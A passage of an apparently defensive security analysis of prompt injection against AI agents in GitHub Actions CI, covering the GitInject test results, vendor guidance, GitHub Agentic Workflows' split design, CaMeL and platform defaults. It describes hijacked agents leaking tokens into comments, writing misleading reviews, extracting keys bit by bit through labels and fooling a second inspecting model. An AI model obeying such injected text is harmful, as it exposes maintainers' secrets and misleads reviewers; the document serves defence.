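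The advice also requires a model that can use a tool, but most of the flaws in the study involved GitHub's `ai-inference` action, which only returns text. Maintainers using that action would have to replace it with an agent that can act. They would do better to fetch the text with an ordinary script and check the model's answer strictly.

The change is easy to make for an agent that already has tools, and it probably helps a little. One drawback is that the agent reads the issue's current text, whereas GitHub's event record keeps the text from when the workflow was triggered.

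### What GitInject measured

Isbarov and colleagues used GitInject to test several restrictions against nine attacks on pull request workflows. Four attacks were designed to steal credentials, four were designed to make a reviewer overlook a flaw, and one ran up the owner's bill. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks, such as spotting missing tests or outdated documentation, to see how much useful work each restriction prevented. They ran every attack and task five times under each restriction.

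| Restriction | Attacks that worked (of 9) | Tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | All |
| No stored checkout credentials | 6 | 5 | Four misleading reviews, theft of the Gemini key, the bill |
| Fewer tools | 5 | 4 | Four misleading reviews, the bill |
| Markdown files removed | 3 | 4 | One theft and one misleading review through the pull request's description, the bill |
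| No stored credentials, fewer tools and no Markdown | 2 | 4 | One misleading review through the description, the bill |
| Trusted authors only | 0 | 4 | None |
| All four restrictions together | 0 | 3 | None |
| Advisory reviewer that can't merge | 9 | 4 | All |

Isbarov and colleagues recommend restricting tools and removing Markdown together, which still let two attacks through, as a baseline for fully automated bots that review outside contributions. Each defence alone made one task fail, and the combination also made only one fail, so both probably interfered with the same task. The test had only five tasks, so these figures give at best a rough idea of how much legitimate work the defences block.

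Removing Markdown stopped all six attacks that used an instruction file. It also prevents the agent from checking changes to documentation and removes any guidance the owners wrote in those files. Loading the owners' version of the instruction file would avoid both problems, but the researchers did not test that option.

Taking away the agent's ability to merge code didn't change the count in the last row of the table, because none of the nine attacks needed it. The researchers counted a theft as successful when the credential appeared in a comment, a misleading review when it omitted the flaw, and the attack on the owner's bill when the model did the expensive work. An agent that can't merge code is still clearly less dangerous than one that can.

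The restriction still gives a person a chance to catch bad code before it enters the project, as long as they don't rely on the misleading review.

### Fewer credentials

If the token is read-only, neither an agent nor an injected shell command can use it to change the repository. The drawback is also the same in both cases, because a triage bot needs write access to label and comment, which are the tasks GitHub added `pull_request_target` for.

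Maintainers who grant write access have to consider what each permission allows. Google's *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance* warns that even a narrowed token can be dangerous, citing `actions: write`, which lets a token control workflows. The attacker who targeted Nx used a token to start the publishing workflow.

Anthropic warns on its security page that injected instructions could extract a permanent token piece by piece over many runs, which is another reason to use the workflow token instead of a personal access token. The workflow token changes with every job, which prevents this gradual extraction but doesn't stop an attacker who gets the whole token and uses it immediately.

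Turning off stored checkout credentials takes one line, `persist-credentials: false`. In GitInject, this stopped three of the four credential thefts without causing any tasks to fail. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses the checkout action, with or without AI. Of the five vendor workflows they tested, only Google's already had this setting.

This setting may help more against prompt injection than against script injection. An injected shell command can search for another copy of the token, for example in the runner's memory, but an agent with few tools may have no other way to get it. The setting doesn't protect the model provider's key, so the theft of the Gemini key still worked.

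Microsoft recommends a separate provider key for each workflow and environment, with alerts for unfamiliar addresses or sudden increases in use. This makes a stolen key less useful and its misuse easier to notice. GitHub went further with its Agentic Workflows. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the company wanted agents to have no access to secrets, because programs on an ordinary runner can see one another's credentials.

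### Fewer tools and less network access

An attacker who injects a command into a shell script can run any program on the runner. Maintainers can often remove an agent's access to the shell, which they can't do for a step that needs it. In GitInject, removing it stopped all four thefts, and the agent failed only the review task that needed a shell.

Limiting an agent to a few commands doesn't necessarily make it safe. Google's workflow in the study allowed only five shell commands, all for reading, searching or printing text, but these were enough for an agent to find a credential and publish it.

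Google now recommends tools for listing, reading and searching files, and advises maintainers to allow shell commands only when necessary. Even a file-reading tool can expose a secret if it runs outside the sandbox, as Microsoft found with Claude. Limiting tools therefore works best when the agent also can't read anything sensitive.

When strangers can start the agent, Anthropic suggests allowing it only a command for viewing issues. Maintainers can also limit how often Claude runs a particular script, for example to two label changes per run. Anthropic cautions that restricting tools slows token theft but may not prevent it.

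Blocking network access stops a malicious script from sending a stolen secret to an outside server. It protects less when an agent can post comments on GitHub. In GitInject, agents published tokens in comments even though the sandbox blocked connections to outside servers. The restriction also makes some work less convenient. OpenAI's default sandbox has no network access, so maintainers have to install any libraries Codex needs before it starts.

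OpenAI also offers a `read-only` mode in which Codex can't change files or use the network. OpenAI warns maintainers not to rely on this mode alone to protect secrets, because Codex still runs with elevated privileges.

Microsoft combines several of these limits in the Agents Rule of Two. An AI workflow should never have all three of these abilities:

- processing text from outsiders;
- reaching secrets or sensitive systems;
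- changing something or communicating externally.

A public triage bot has to read strangers' text and post its results, so its agent shouldn't be able to reach any secrets. But the agent usually needs the model provider's API key to run, so maintainers have to keep the key out of its reach or divide the work between jobs. Keeping secrets from the agent also doesn't stop an attacker from making it post a misleading review, because that requires no secrets.

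### Separate caches and release credentials

Separate caches and separate release credentials limit the damage after an injection has succeeded, so they work the same way whether the attacker injected a script or a prompt. At Cline, either precaution could have stopped the attack Khan described from spreading from the triage bot to the production releases. But release jobs take longer because they download their libraries again, and maintainers have more credentials to manage.

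GitHub recommends replacing stored cloud credentials with OpenID Connect, which lets a job prove its identity to an outside service and receive temporary access. The service can restrict that access to a particular repository or workflow. npm's trusted publishing similarly uses short-lived tokens specific to one workflow, according to Mozilla's *GitHub/Repository Security/GitHub Workflows & Actions*. Maintainers still have to revoke or block the old tokens separately, as was the case at Cline.

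An attacker may also steal the credential that proves the job's identity, as RyotaK did. A triage job that doesn't use this credential to contact an outside service shouldn't have permission to request it.

### Checking who starts the agent

A caller gate works well against script injection when the person who starts the workflow also writes the dangerous text. It can also stop a stranger from attacking an agent this way. GitInject's filter on pull request authors blocked all nine attacks, but Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge that this result reflects their choice of attacks, all of which came from people outside the trusted list. The filter wouldn't help if a malicious instruction file were already in the project.

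The filter works by refusing to serve outsiders. It broke only one of the five test tasks, but a public project would lose automated review for every contributor who isn't on the list. A strict filter also removes most of the reason for having a triage bot.

A caller gate also doesn't check who wrote the text the agent reads. If a maintainer asks Claude to look into a stranger's bug report, the maintainer passes the check and Claude reads the report. Anthropic's action has a separate setting that lists the users whose comments Claude may see. This is closer to what the maintainer needs, though Claude may miss useful comments from people who aren't on the list.

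Anthropic labels the option to admit users without write access "RISKY" and says to use it only for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as labelling issues. It also warns maintainers against allowing all bots, because the action doesn't check whether an allowed bot has any rights in the repository.

### Approving a run and the "safe to test" label

GitHub (2021) requires a maintainer to approve workflow runs from first-time contributors. This resembles the older "safe to test" label, because in both cases a maintainer looks at the contribution before the workflow starts. According to GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks*, owners can change the requirement for a repository, an organisation or an enterprise.

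If the maintainer refuses to approve a run, the agent never starts, so it can't leak a credential, write a misleading review or spend the owner's money. If the maintainer approves, the agent has the same tools and reads the same text as it would without the approval step. Isbarov and colleagues therefore did not score approval in their comparison.

When maintainers approve code for testing, they look for harmful changes to programs and build files. Before approving an agent's run, they also have to check ordinary sentences, including some that GitHub's website doesn't display. Anthropic's action removes HTML comments, invisible characters and several other kinds of hidden text before Claude reads a contribution. Anthropic also advises maintainers to review the raw text, because attackers may find new ways to hide instructions.

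With either kind of approval, the material may change after the maintainer reviews it. Fetching the reviewed commit by its hash solves this for code, but issues and comments have no hash, so an action has to compare their edit times with the time of the trigger. CodeAnt AI found a way around such a check in Anthropic's action, and Anthropic rated the flaw high severity.

GitHub's approval setting also misses the most common route, because it covers pull requests from forks, while most of the flaws that Wang and colleagues confirmed involved an issue's title or body. Nor does it hold back `pull_request_target` workflows. Requiring a label can cover more cases, because maintainers can set a triage workflow to start only after they have labelled an issue. Wang and colleagues recommend maintainer-applied labels as one of several checks.

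Both methods take up maintainers' time, which the bot was supposed to save. Checking a contribution for suspicious text may be quicker than reviewing it fully, but contributors still have to wait for someone to do it. GitHub deletes a run if nobody approves it within 30 days.

Flutter's prompt file places the approval later, after Gemini has read the request and posted a plan. A maintainer has to approve the plan before Gemini carries it out, and can therefore judge the proposed actions instead of guessing how Gemini will interpret the request. But Gemini has already read the stranger's text by then, so the approval doesn't protect any credential Gemini could reach while writing the plan.

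### What the vendors recommend

The four vendors' guidance overlaps considerably, although GitHub's covers both ordinary workflows and its own agents.

| Vendor | Who starts the workflow | Text from outsiders | Credentials and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with write access, by default | The action removes hidden text; maintainers should also read the raw text | A short-lived token and as few tools as possible |
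| OpenAI | People with write access, by default | Clean it and look for hidden text before Codex reads it | No administrator rights for Codex, which should run last in its job |
| Google | Preferably a maintainer, by hand, and not on forks | Decide whether it is trusted, and harden the workflow if not | Minimal token permissions and a short list of tools |
| GitHub | Maintainers can require approval for forks | Use an environment variable or pass it to an action | No secrets for agents in Agentic Workflows |

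GitHub's advice in the third column prevents script injection but not prompt injection.

Google tightened Gemini CLI in April 2026 after a flaw let attackers bypass its limits on trusted folders and permitted tools. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, when the folder trust feature is on, Gemini CLI now stops an automated run in an untrusted folder unless maintainers have explicitly chosen to trust that folder.

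Maintainers usually make that choice by setting `GEMINI_CLI_TRUST_WORKSPACE` to `true`. Google tells those who process only trusted data to set it straight away, and everyone else to harden the workflow first. Both groups end up with the same setting, so a reviewer can't tell from it whether anyone hardened the workflow.

The vendors don't always follow their own advice in their examples. OpenAI tells maintainers to pass the name of a pull request's target branch through an environment variable, but as of May 2026, a sample workflow in its guide pasted that name directly into a shell script. The danger is small because outsiders can't create branches in the target repository, but someone who copies the pattern might use it for text that outsiders control.

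The same sample gives the job that runs Codex permission to write to pull requests, although a second job posts the review. An older sample in OpenAI's repository is safer because it gives Codex a read-only token and limits write access to the second job.

Anthropic's sample triage workflow, which let any user start Claude, also placed no limits on Claude's tools in the version that Isbarov and colleagues tested. If Claude had followed an injected instruction, the workflow's settings would have done little to restrict its actions.

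## Does separating analysis from privileged execution work for a model?

Maintainers can restrict an agent more tightly if it doesn't have to change the project itself. In the split workflow that GitHub Security Lab recommended for pull requests, one job handles a stranger's material without privileges, and a second, privileged job acts on its limited results. With a model, the design works like this:

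1. The model reads the stranger's text in a job that has no secrets and no write access.
2. It returns a limited result, such as a list of labels.
3. Ordinary code compares the result with rules that the maintainers have set.
4. A second job, which has write access, carries out the permitted action.

An injected instruction can still change the model's answer in the second step, but the rest of the design limits what an attacker gains from that.

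OpenAI built its labelling bot this way but left out part of the third step. The script never checked the model's labels against the 24 listed in the prompt.

### How GitHub Agentic Workflows divides the work

GitHub offers a ready-made version of the split, GitHub Agentic Workflows. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that it became generally available on October 28, 2026. Maintainers describe a task in a Markdown file, with the trigger, permissions and permitted outputs at the top. A compiler turns the file into an ordinary workflow, which runs GitHub Copilot by default or another agent, such as Claude Code or Codex.

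GitHub designed the system on the assumption that an agent "will try to read and write state that it shouldn't". GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the stages of a run. For a triage bot, they are:

1. One job checks whether the person who opened the issue may start the workflow. Another cleans the issue's text.
2. The agent reads the issue in a job with a read-only token. It runs in a container, an isolated environment on the runner, and a firewall lets it reach only listed sites. A separate container holds the model provider's key and forwards the agent's requests to the provider.
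3. To request a change, the agent calls a tool that records the request in a file. Nothing happens on GitHub yet.
4. A second agent searches the recorded requests for leaked secrets, malicious code and other signs of an attack. If it finds any, the workflow stops.
5. Jobs with write access check the requests against the maintainers' limits, clean their text and carry them out.

The cleaning in the first stage blocks links to unlisted sites, strips control characters and shortens very long text, but it doesn't remove instructions. It changes the brackets around a hidden HTML comment to parentheses, but the words inside still reach the agent. GitHub's diagram labels the result "Safe for AI consumption", which is too optimistic, since an instruction written as an ordinary sentence passes through unchanged.

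The later stages provide more of the protection. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, maintainers declare which kinds of change an agent may request and how many. If they allow comments, for example, the agent may post one per run unless they raise the limit. By default, the comment goes to the issue that started the workflow, and the agent can't choose another. The same default for labels would have prevented the flaw in Google's example workflow, where the model's answer determined which issues received labels.

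The agent and the write jobs exchange data only through an artifact. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) prohibits using shared folders, environment variables or network connections instead. In OpenAI's workflow for finding duplicate issues, a shared folder had let the first agent plant an instruction file for the second.

Keeping secrets from a coding agent is inconvenient because the agent needs compilers and other programs that are already on the runner. Installing a second copy of everything in the container would be slow and require a longer list of permitted sites. GitHub instead gives the agent read-only access to the runner's files and covers selected folders with empty ones. This is more convenient than full isolation, but it protects the secrets only if someone covers the right folders.

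### How much can an attacker get through a list of labels?

As an illustration, suppose a labelling bot may apply up to three of twelve labels to the issue that started it. There is one way to choose no labels, 12 ways to choose one, 66 ways to choose two and 220 ways to choose three:

1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299

An attacker who controlled the model completely could therefore choose among at most 299 outcomes in one run, which is about eight bits of information.

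The table compares this bot with three other imaginary ones. The third row assumes that the model may also choose which of 1,000 open issues to label. The last row assumes a comment of exactly 100 characters, all lower-case letters or spaces, which is far more restricted than any real comment.

| What the model may return | Possible outcomes | Information | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
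| A verdict of approve or reject | 2 | 1 bit | Approval of flawed code |
| Up to three of twelve labels | 299 | About 8 bits | Wrong labels on the attacker's own issue |
| The same labels on any of 1,000 issues | 298,001 | About 18 bits | Wrong labels on someone else's issue |
| A comment of 100 characters | 27¹⁰⁰ | About 475 bits | A false statement in the project's name, or any short secret the agent can read |

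Even after its text is cleaned, a comment is far less restricted than the labelling bot's output. GitHub's write jobs remove HTML comments, replace links to unlisted sites and limit the length to half a megabyte, but a comment can still quote a paragraph from a private file or tell a user to install the wrong package. If maintainers declare no outputs, GitHub lets the agent open one issue per run, so even the default output is free text.

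The labelling bot's limit depends on settings that are easy to get wrong. GitHub has separate settings for the number of labels per request and the number of requests. A maintainer who allowed three labels per request but kept the default of five requests would let the agent choose any of the 4,096 combinations of the twelve labels. A label request can also include a written rationale. The figure of 299 holds only if the maintainer allows one request and excludes the rationale.

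The figure also covers only the labels, but in a public repository strangers may be able to read the run's logs and artifacts. GitHub removes secrets from the agent's files before saving them, but it searches for exact matches, so it would miss an encoded secret. Encoded credentials got past GitHub's scanner in the same way in Guan's attack on Copilot.

Even without the logs, an agent with a narrow output can leak a secret it can read. A random key of 40 letters and digits contains about 238 bits. An attacker who could make the labelling bot reveal eight bits per run would need at least 30 runs to get the whole key, and opening 30 issues is free. Anthropic warns about this slow extraction of permanent tokens. Keeping the key away from the agent prevents it, however many runs the attacker triggers.

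### The model still chooses among the permitted actions

If the isolation holds and the maintainers have configured it correctly, the split limits which actions are possible, but it doesn't affect which of them the model chooses. GitHub's specification lists this as a remaining risk, describing it as "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content within configured limits", and suggests monitoring and periodic review.

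The number of possible outputs has little effect on the harm they can do. The approve-or-reject bot in the table has the smallest output of the four, but the most dangerous one if a maintainer relies on it. When an instruction file causes the bot to overlook a flaw, the bot still returns a correctly formatted verdict. Ordinary code can check that the verdict is "approve" or "reject", but it can't determine which is right, so a wrong verdict reaches the privileged step unchanged.

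Labels can also have serious consequences because some projects use them to start other workflows. If the list of permitted labels included "safe to test", a workflow that relied on that label would treat the model's choice as a maintainer's approval. GitHub lets maintainers block such labels by pattern.

GitHub's list of possible outputs lets an agent ask to start another workflow, to merge a pull request that has met certain conditions (an experimental feature), or to approve a workflow run that is waiting for a maintainer. If a maintainer allowed the approval output for an agent that reads strangers' pull requests, the model would be able to give the approval that GitHub introduced for first-time contributors. A separate job with narrow permissions would still perform the write, but this would help little because those permissions would cover the dangerous action.

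Maintainers can require a person to approve the write job before it runs, and GitHub explains how to do this with a rule that the agent can't influence. The reviewer sees the agent's proposed actions, which aren't available to someone who approves the whole run before it starts. This method suits a bot that opens a few pull requests a week better than one that labels every issue, because checking the labels would take about as long as choosing them.

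A hijacked agent can also waste money without requesting any change. The separate container hides the provider's key but still forwards whatever the agent sends. According to Rojas, GitHub limits each run to $10 by default, but anyone who can start the workflow repeatedly can spend that amount each time.

### A second model as an inspector

The detection job in the fourth stage is the only check meant to assess whether the agent's requests make sense. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the job looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code changes. It uses the same AI engine as the first agent unless the maintainers choose another. If the job crashes, nothing reaches the write jobs.

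This check is itself vulnerable to prompt injection, because the second agent reads text that the first one wrote. An attacker who controls the first agent may be able to include instructions for the second. If both agents use the same model, they may also make the same mistake. The damage is limited, though, because the second agent can only pass or block the requests. If it wrongly passes them, the maintainers' limits still apply.

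The second agent is unlikely to catch a misleading review. It sees the first agent's instructions, output and any proposed code changes, but not the live repository. A favourable review of flawed code contains no secret or malicious change, so the second agent may find nothing suspicious in it.

Maintainers can add conventional scanners to this job or replace the model with them. These scanners can't follow injected instructions, and they are good at searching for credentials. Maintainers can also turn the whole job off.

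### Direct write access and custom jobs

GitHub's protections cover only the standard route. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports, and GitHub confirms, that a workflow loses them wherever its maintainers grant direct write permissions or add custom jobs.

If maintainers give the agent's own job direct write permissions, the agent can change the project without recording a request, which removes the split between analysis and privileged execution. In March 2026, GitHub's compiler rejected workflows that granted write access in their main permissions, according to GitHub's *Permissions*, but it didn't apply the rule to custom jobs.

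The compiler made an exception for the permission that lets a job prove its identity to an outside service. GitHub called this permission "safe to use" in March because it can't change the repository. But RyotaK had exchanged such a proof for a token that could change Anthropic's code, and Pillar Security later used a cloud credential on the runner to take over a Google project. GitHub's October guidance still allows the permission, but the compiler now reminds maintainers to check which workflows the outside service trusts.

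Custom jobs handle tasks the standard outputs don't cover, such as posting to Slack. According to GitHub's *Custom Safe Outputs*, these jobs can use any of the repository's secrets and receive free text from the agent. They also run outside the firewall, as GitHub's *Custom Steps and Jobs* explains.

A custom job is therefore a privileged program that acts on a model's answer, and its safety depends on how its author writes the script. In GitHub's Slack example, the script reads the agent's message into a variable and encodes it as data before sending it. A maintainer who instead pasted the message into a shell command would create a prompt-to-script flaw in a job that holds secrets.

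Even the correct version lets the model send any message to the people in the Slack channel. GitHub also supports inputs with a fixed list of choices. A custom job that picked one of five prepared messages would be much closer to the labelling bot, though less informative.

### Private data and shared caches

The split also fails if the first job can read private data and the second can publish a reply, as in the GitLost attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows.

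Some organisations want their agents to work across several repositories, including private ones. When GitHub (2026) announced the public preview in June, it quoted an employee of the car retailer Carvana who praised the system for supporting this. According to Rojas, the general release added enclaves, which are isolated environments meant to prevent leaks in such workflows. A simpler precaution is to restrict any agent that answers strangers to publicly readable content.

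A shared cache can also connect the two sides, as it did in Worty and Madder's attack on Codex. They first had to break out of the agent's sandbox, so the split depends on the isolation working. GitHub likewise assumes that its firewall, containers and virtual machines work.

GitHub Agentic Workflows also has a kind of cache where agents keep notes from one run to the next. An attacker could use these notes to plant an instruction for a later, more trusted agent. GitHub's specification therefore sorts runs into four trust levels and stores the notes from each level separately. Maintainers have to separate caches they set up themselves in the same way, and GitHub tells them not to let untrusted pull requests and protected branches share a cache that both can write to.

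### Keeping untrusted text away from the agent

The four levels of trust also determine what an agent can read. From strictest to loosest, they are `merged`, `approved`, `unapproved` and `none`. In a public repository, GitHub applies `approved` by default, so the agent sees only content from the project's owners, members and collaborators. A gateway removes everything else when the agent requests an issue or comment from GitHub.

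The gateway's filtering comes closer to preventing prompt injection than anything in the write jobs, because the agent never sees the removed text. Unlike a caller gate, it also helps when a maintainer starts the agent. For example, if a maintainer asked a bot to summarise a discussion, the gateway would leave out strangers' comments.

Integrity filtering works poorly for a triage bot, which has to read strangers' issues. GitHub tells maintainers to choose `none` for triage if they need content from all users. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* suggests `unapproved` as a compromise, which excludes first-time accounts but admits regular contributors. Many bug reports come from people who have never contributed before, so a project that chose `unapproved` would still have to sort those reports by hand.

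### The same idea in general agent designs

Developers face this problem wherever an agent reads untrusted text, and researchers have proposed several general rules and designs.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The GitLost agent had all three. Splitting the workflow into two jobs didn't help, because the second job sent out what the first had read. Maintainers therefore have to check for this combination across the whole workflow instead of in each job.

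Meta introduced the Agents Rule of Two, which Microsoft recommends for AI workflows, in October 2025. The rule broadens the third ability to include changing anything, and it calls for human supervision or another reliable check when an agent needs all three. Willison objected that two abilities can be enough to cause harm. For example, a bot that approves pull requests in a public repository reads strangers' text and can change things, so it can cause harm without access to private data.

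*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent on the principle that once it has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The labelling bot resembles the map-reduce pattern, in which a separate model call reads each untrusted document and returns a restricted value, such as yes or no. In the dual LLM pattern, one model uses tools without seeing the untrusted text, while a second reads the text but has no tools.

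Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use case studies to discuss the loss of usefulness, but don't measure it. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of language model, and recommend building agents for particular tasks. This advice suits CI fairly well, since many CI bots do only one job.

CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, extends the dual LLM idea. A model that sees only the user's request writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, without tools, extracts information from untrusted text when the program needs it. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks rules before each action. For example, an email could supply a wrong address, but the rules could stop the program from sending a confidential file there.

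*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) tested CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark. An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence, and used nearly three times as many tokens. The tasks included handling email and bank payments, so the loss could be larger or smaller in CI.

CaMeL needs a trusted request that determines the plan. "Label this issue" qualifies because the steps are the same whatever the issue contains. "Fix the bug in this issue" is harder because the stranger's text largely determines what the agent should do. Debenedetti and colleagues also exclude attacks that only change the content of a text, such as making a summary misleading. A misleading code review is an attack of this kind, so CaMeL, like GitHub's split, would not prevent it.

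*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The model must write the whole plan, including alternative branches, before it sees anything untrusted. Usefulness fell much more here, with the protected agents keeping at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The plan prevented injected instructions from adding steps. But an attacker could still change what appeared on the screen and steer the agent into the wrong branch of its plan, much as an issue's author could steer a labelling bot towards the wrong permitted label.

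## Who has to fix the flaws: maintainers, action authors or platforms?

Split workflows, narrow permissions and caller gates protect only the projects that use them. GitHub left most of these choices to maintainers until late 2025, when it began changing more defaults for existing projects.

### How GitHub's defaults changed

GitHub introduced the `permissions` setting in April 2021 but kept write access as the default, so the setting protected only the workflows whose authors used it (GitHub, 2021).

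The read-only default of February 2023 did not apply to all new repositories, let alone old ones, because GitHub explained that a new repository inherits its organisation's setting. A company that joined GitHub in 2019 and never changed the setting could create a repository today whose workflows start with write access. In a post about a new security tool, GitHub acknowledged that old defaults had left many workflows with write access they didn't need. It also warned that switching to read-only could break workflows that relied on write access.

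GitHub's later changes did reach existing projects. The table shows which known attacks each change would have stopped if it had applied at the time and the attacker had tried nothing else.

| Change | Automatic for existing projects? | Would have stopped | Would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only tokens, February 2023 | No | Nx, if the change had covered old repositories | Angular and Cline, whose tokens were already restricted |
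| `pull_request_target` uses only the default branch's workflow file, December 2025 | Yes | Nx, if the attacker used an old branch, as the maintainers believe | Trivy, attacked after the change |
| Checkout action refuses code from forks, June 2026 | Yes, unless the workflow names an exact version | Probably Trivy and the attempt on ambient-code's AI reviewer | Akri, where a comment started the workflow |
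| Read-only cache for runs that outsiders can start, June 2026 | Yes | Angular, and probably Cline | Nx, where the attacker didn't use the cache |
| `pull_request_target` blocked by default, December 2026 | Yes, in public repositories | Nx, Trivy and the attempt on ambient-code | Cline, where an issue started the workflow |

GitHub planned to extend the checkout change to older versions on July 16 but moved the date. By July 30, workflows that used a general label such as `v4` had received it, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026). Workflows that name an exact commit, a precaution against tampering that GitHub recommends, have to be updated separately, so they get the safer defaults later.

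GitHub also owns npm, where two changes would have limited the damage from the malicious Nx and Cline releases. Both releases relied on scripts that run during installation, and GitHub says npm version 12 disables such scripts by default. Staged publishing holds a release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, so a stolen npm token is not enough to publish. But maintainers have to turn this feature on themselves. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) observes that the moderate changes are automatic but the strongest protections remain optional.

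### Did advice or defaults do more?

Nobody appears to have measured how many attacks either has prevented, and most of the new defaults are less than a year old. But there is good evidence that developers often leave defaults alone. *Beyond the YAML File* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 99.8% of workflows had excessive permissions under the old read-write default.

*An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of workflows declared no token permissions, four years after GitHub introduced the setting. In those workflows, the default determined what an attacker could do with the token. The study treats all these tokens as having write access, but that is true only where the old default still applies. In newer organisations, a workflow that declares no permissions normally gets a read-only token.

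Old branches allow a more direct comparison between fixes by maintainers and fixes by the platform. In a guide for maintainers, Dylan Birtolo of GitHub advised reviewing every publicly visible branch, which Nx's maintainers failed to do in August 2025. GitHub noted that after the change that December, maintainers no longer had to update all their outdated branches to fix a `pull_request_target` workflow.

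Advice is still useful once somebody has noticed a flaw. Datadog fixed its workflows within nine hours, using remedies that GitHub had recommended for years. Birtolo considers workflow injection relatively easy to fix but says lack of awareness is one of the biggest obstacles. A safer default also protects maintainers who have never heard of the flaw.

Preventing script injection, though, still depends on maintainers following the advice. The changes in the table limit which workflows an outsider can start and what an injected command can reach, but none of them stops a workflow from pasting an issue's title into a shell script.

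### The case for holding maintainers responsible

GitHub warned maintainers in its documentation about running untrusted code under `pull_request_target` (The Hacker News, 2026). Some projects need that trigger, for example to report test coverage. GitHub kept the checkout action's opt-out for them and told maintainers to treat using the opt-out as a deliberate security decision.

Stricter defaults can also inconvenience projects that did nothing wrong. GitHub explains that some workflows can no longer save to the cache, so their maintainers need a separate workflow to fill it. The December 2025 change also altered how GitHub checks branch rules for protected secrets, and some maintainers had to rewrite those rules to keep their workflows running.

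Only the maintainers know what their workflows are for, and GitHub has given them more ways to restrict those workflows. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) previewed policies that specify who may start workflows and which events may trigger them, and the policies were generally available by September. Administrators can test a policy before enforcing it to see which runs it would block, but they have to know the feature exists and decide what to allow.

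However, maintainers could not control everything that made their workflows dangerous. Angular's developers, for example, had no setting to stop their test workflow from writing to the cache. GitHub later asked users for feedback on this problem and has since added a `cache-mode` setting to solve it.

GitHub (2026) also admitted in its March 2026 roadmap that sharing secrets with a repository or an organisation made them "difficult to use safely". It planned to let owners tie a secret to a particular branch or workflow.

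GitHub and maintainers share responsibility for one recent safeguard. Since July 28, 2026, GitHub has held public-repository workflow runs that it considers potentially malicious until someone with write access approves them. It introduced this safeguard after attackers used stolen credentials to add malicious workflows. TechRepublic points out that GitHub has not disclosed how it selects these runs or how many false alarms it expects, and that maintainers still have to decide what evidence they need before approving one.

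### What AI actions allow by default

Maintainers who install an AI action also depend on the defaults its authors chose. For each of the main actions, the table lists who can start the model by default and one official workflow that researchers found vulnerable or unsafe.

| Action | Who can start the model by default? | Problem in an official workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's `claude-code-action` | People with write access | The sample triage workflow admitted everyone |
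| OpenAI's `codex-action` | People with write access | OpenAI's labelling bot admitted everyone and did not check labels against its list |
| Google's `run-gemini-cli` | Anyone the workflow admits | The example triage workflow let the model choose which issues to label |
| GitHub's `ai-inference` | Anyone the workflow admits | The template for summarising issues pasted the model's answer into a shell script |

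A maintainer can disable Anthropic's or OpenAI's check with one setting, `allowed_non_write_users: "*"` or `allow-users: "*"`. Daelman calls Anthropic's setting extremely dangerous. The workflow's author has to add a check when using either of the other two actions. The model in `ai-inference` can only return text by default, but Daelman notes that `enable-github-mcp` gives it access to GitHub tools. A workflow with that setting can have a prompt-to-agent flaw as well as a prompt-to-script flaw.

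Wang and colleagues found that most of the effective caller checks came from the action, which supports safer defaults. They recommend that action authors build in these checks, keep trusted instructions separate from outside text, and restrict the format of the model's answers where possible. If the action also checked each label, maintainers wouldn't each have to write the same script.

Many people copy official example workflows, so the flaws in them weaken the case for blaming maintainers. Even OWASP, which publishes guidance on securing GitHub Actions, made a similar mistake. It fixed a prompt-to-script flaw in the repository of its mobile security testing guide after Wang and colleagues reported it.

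Vendors also can't fix existing copies of a template by correcting the original. For example, many workflows still use GitHub's old summary template. However, a fix inside an action can reach projects that follow a general version label without any edits to their workflow files.

Wang and colleagues also told Google that a caller check was needed, and Google added their concern to its security guidance. Each workflow's author has to apply that guidance, as with GitHub's early advice on script injection.

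A public triage bot has to serve strangers, so neither a default caller check nor a block on issue triggers would suit it. Action authors can limit the agent's tools and outputs by default, but maintainers still have to decide which tasks are safe enough to automate.

### How vendors handled the reports

Google fixed Gemini CLI's triage workflow within four days of Aikido's report, according to Daelman, whereas Cline removed its bot only after Khan went public.

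The vendors' responses to Comment and Control, Guan's attacks on three agents, were less clear to users. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic paid $100, GitHub $500 and Google $1,337. Google had paid Khan more than 20 times as much for the Angular flaw.

Guan sent the Claude finding to Anthropic in October 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens. After confirming that it could, the company raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid the bounty in November. It also added security advice to its documentation.

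GitHub first described the Copilot attack as a known issue that it could not reproduce. It later paid the bounty and told the researchers that their work had "sparked some great internal discussions".

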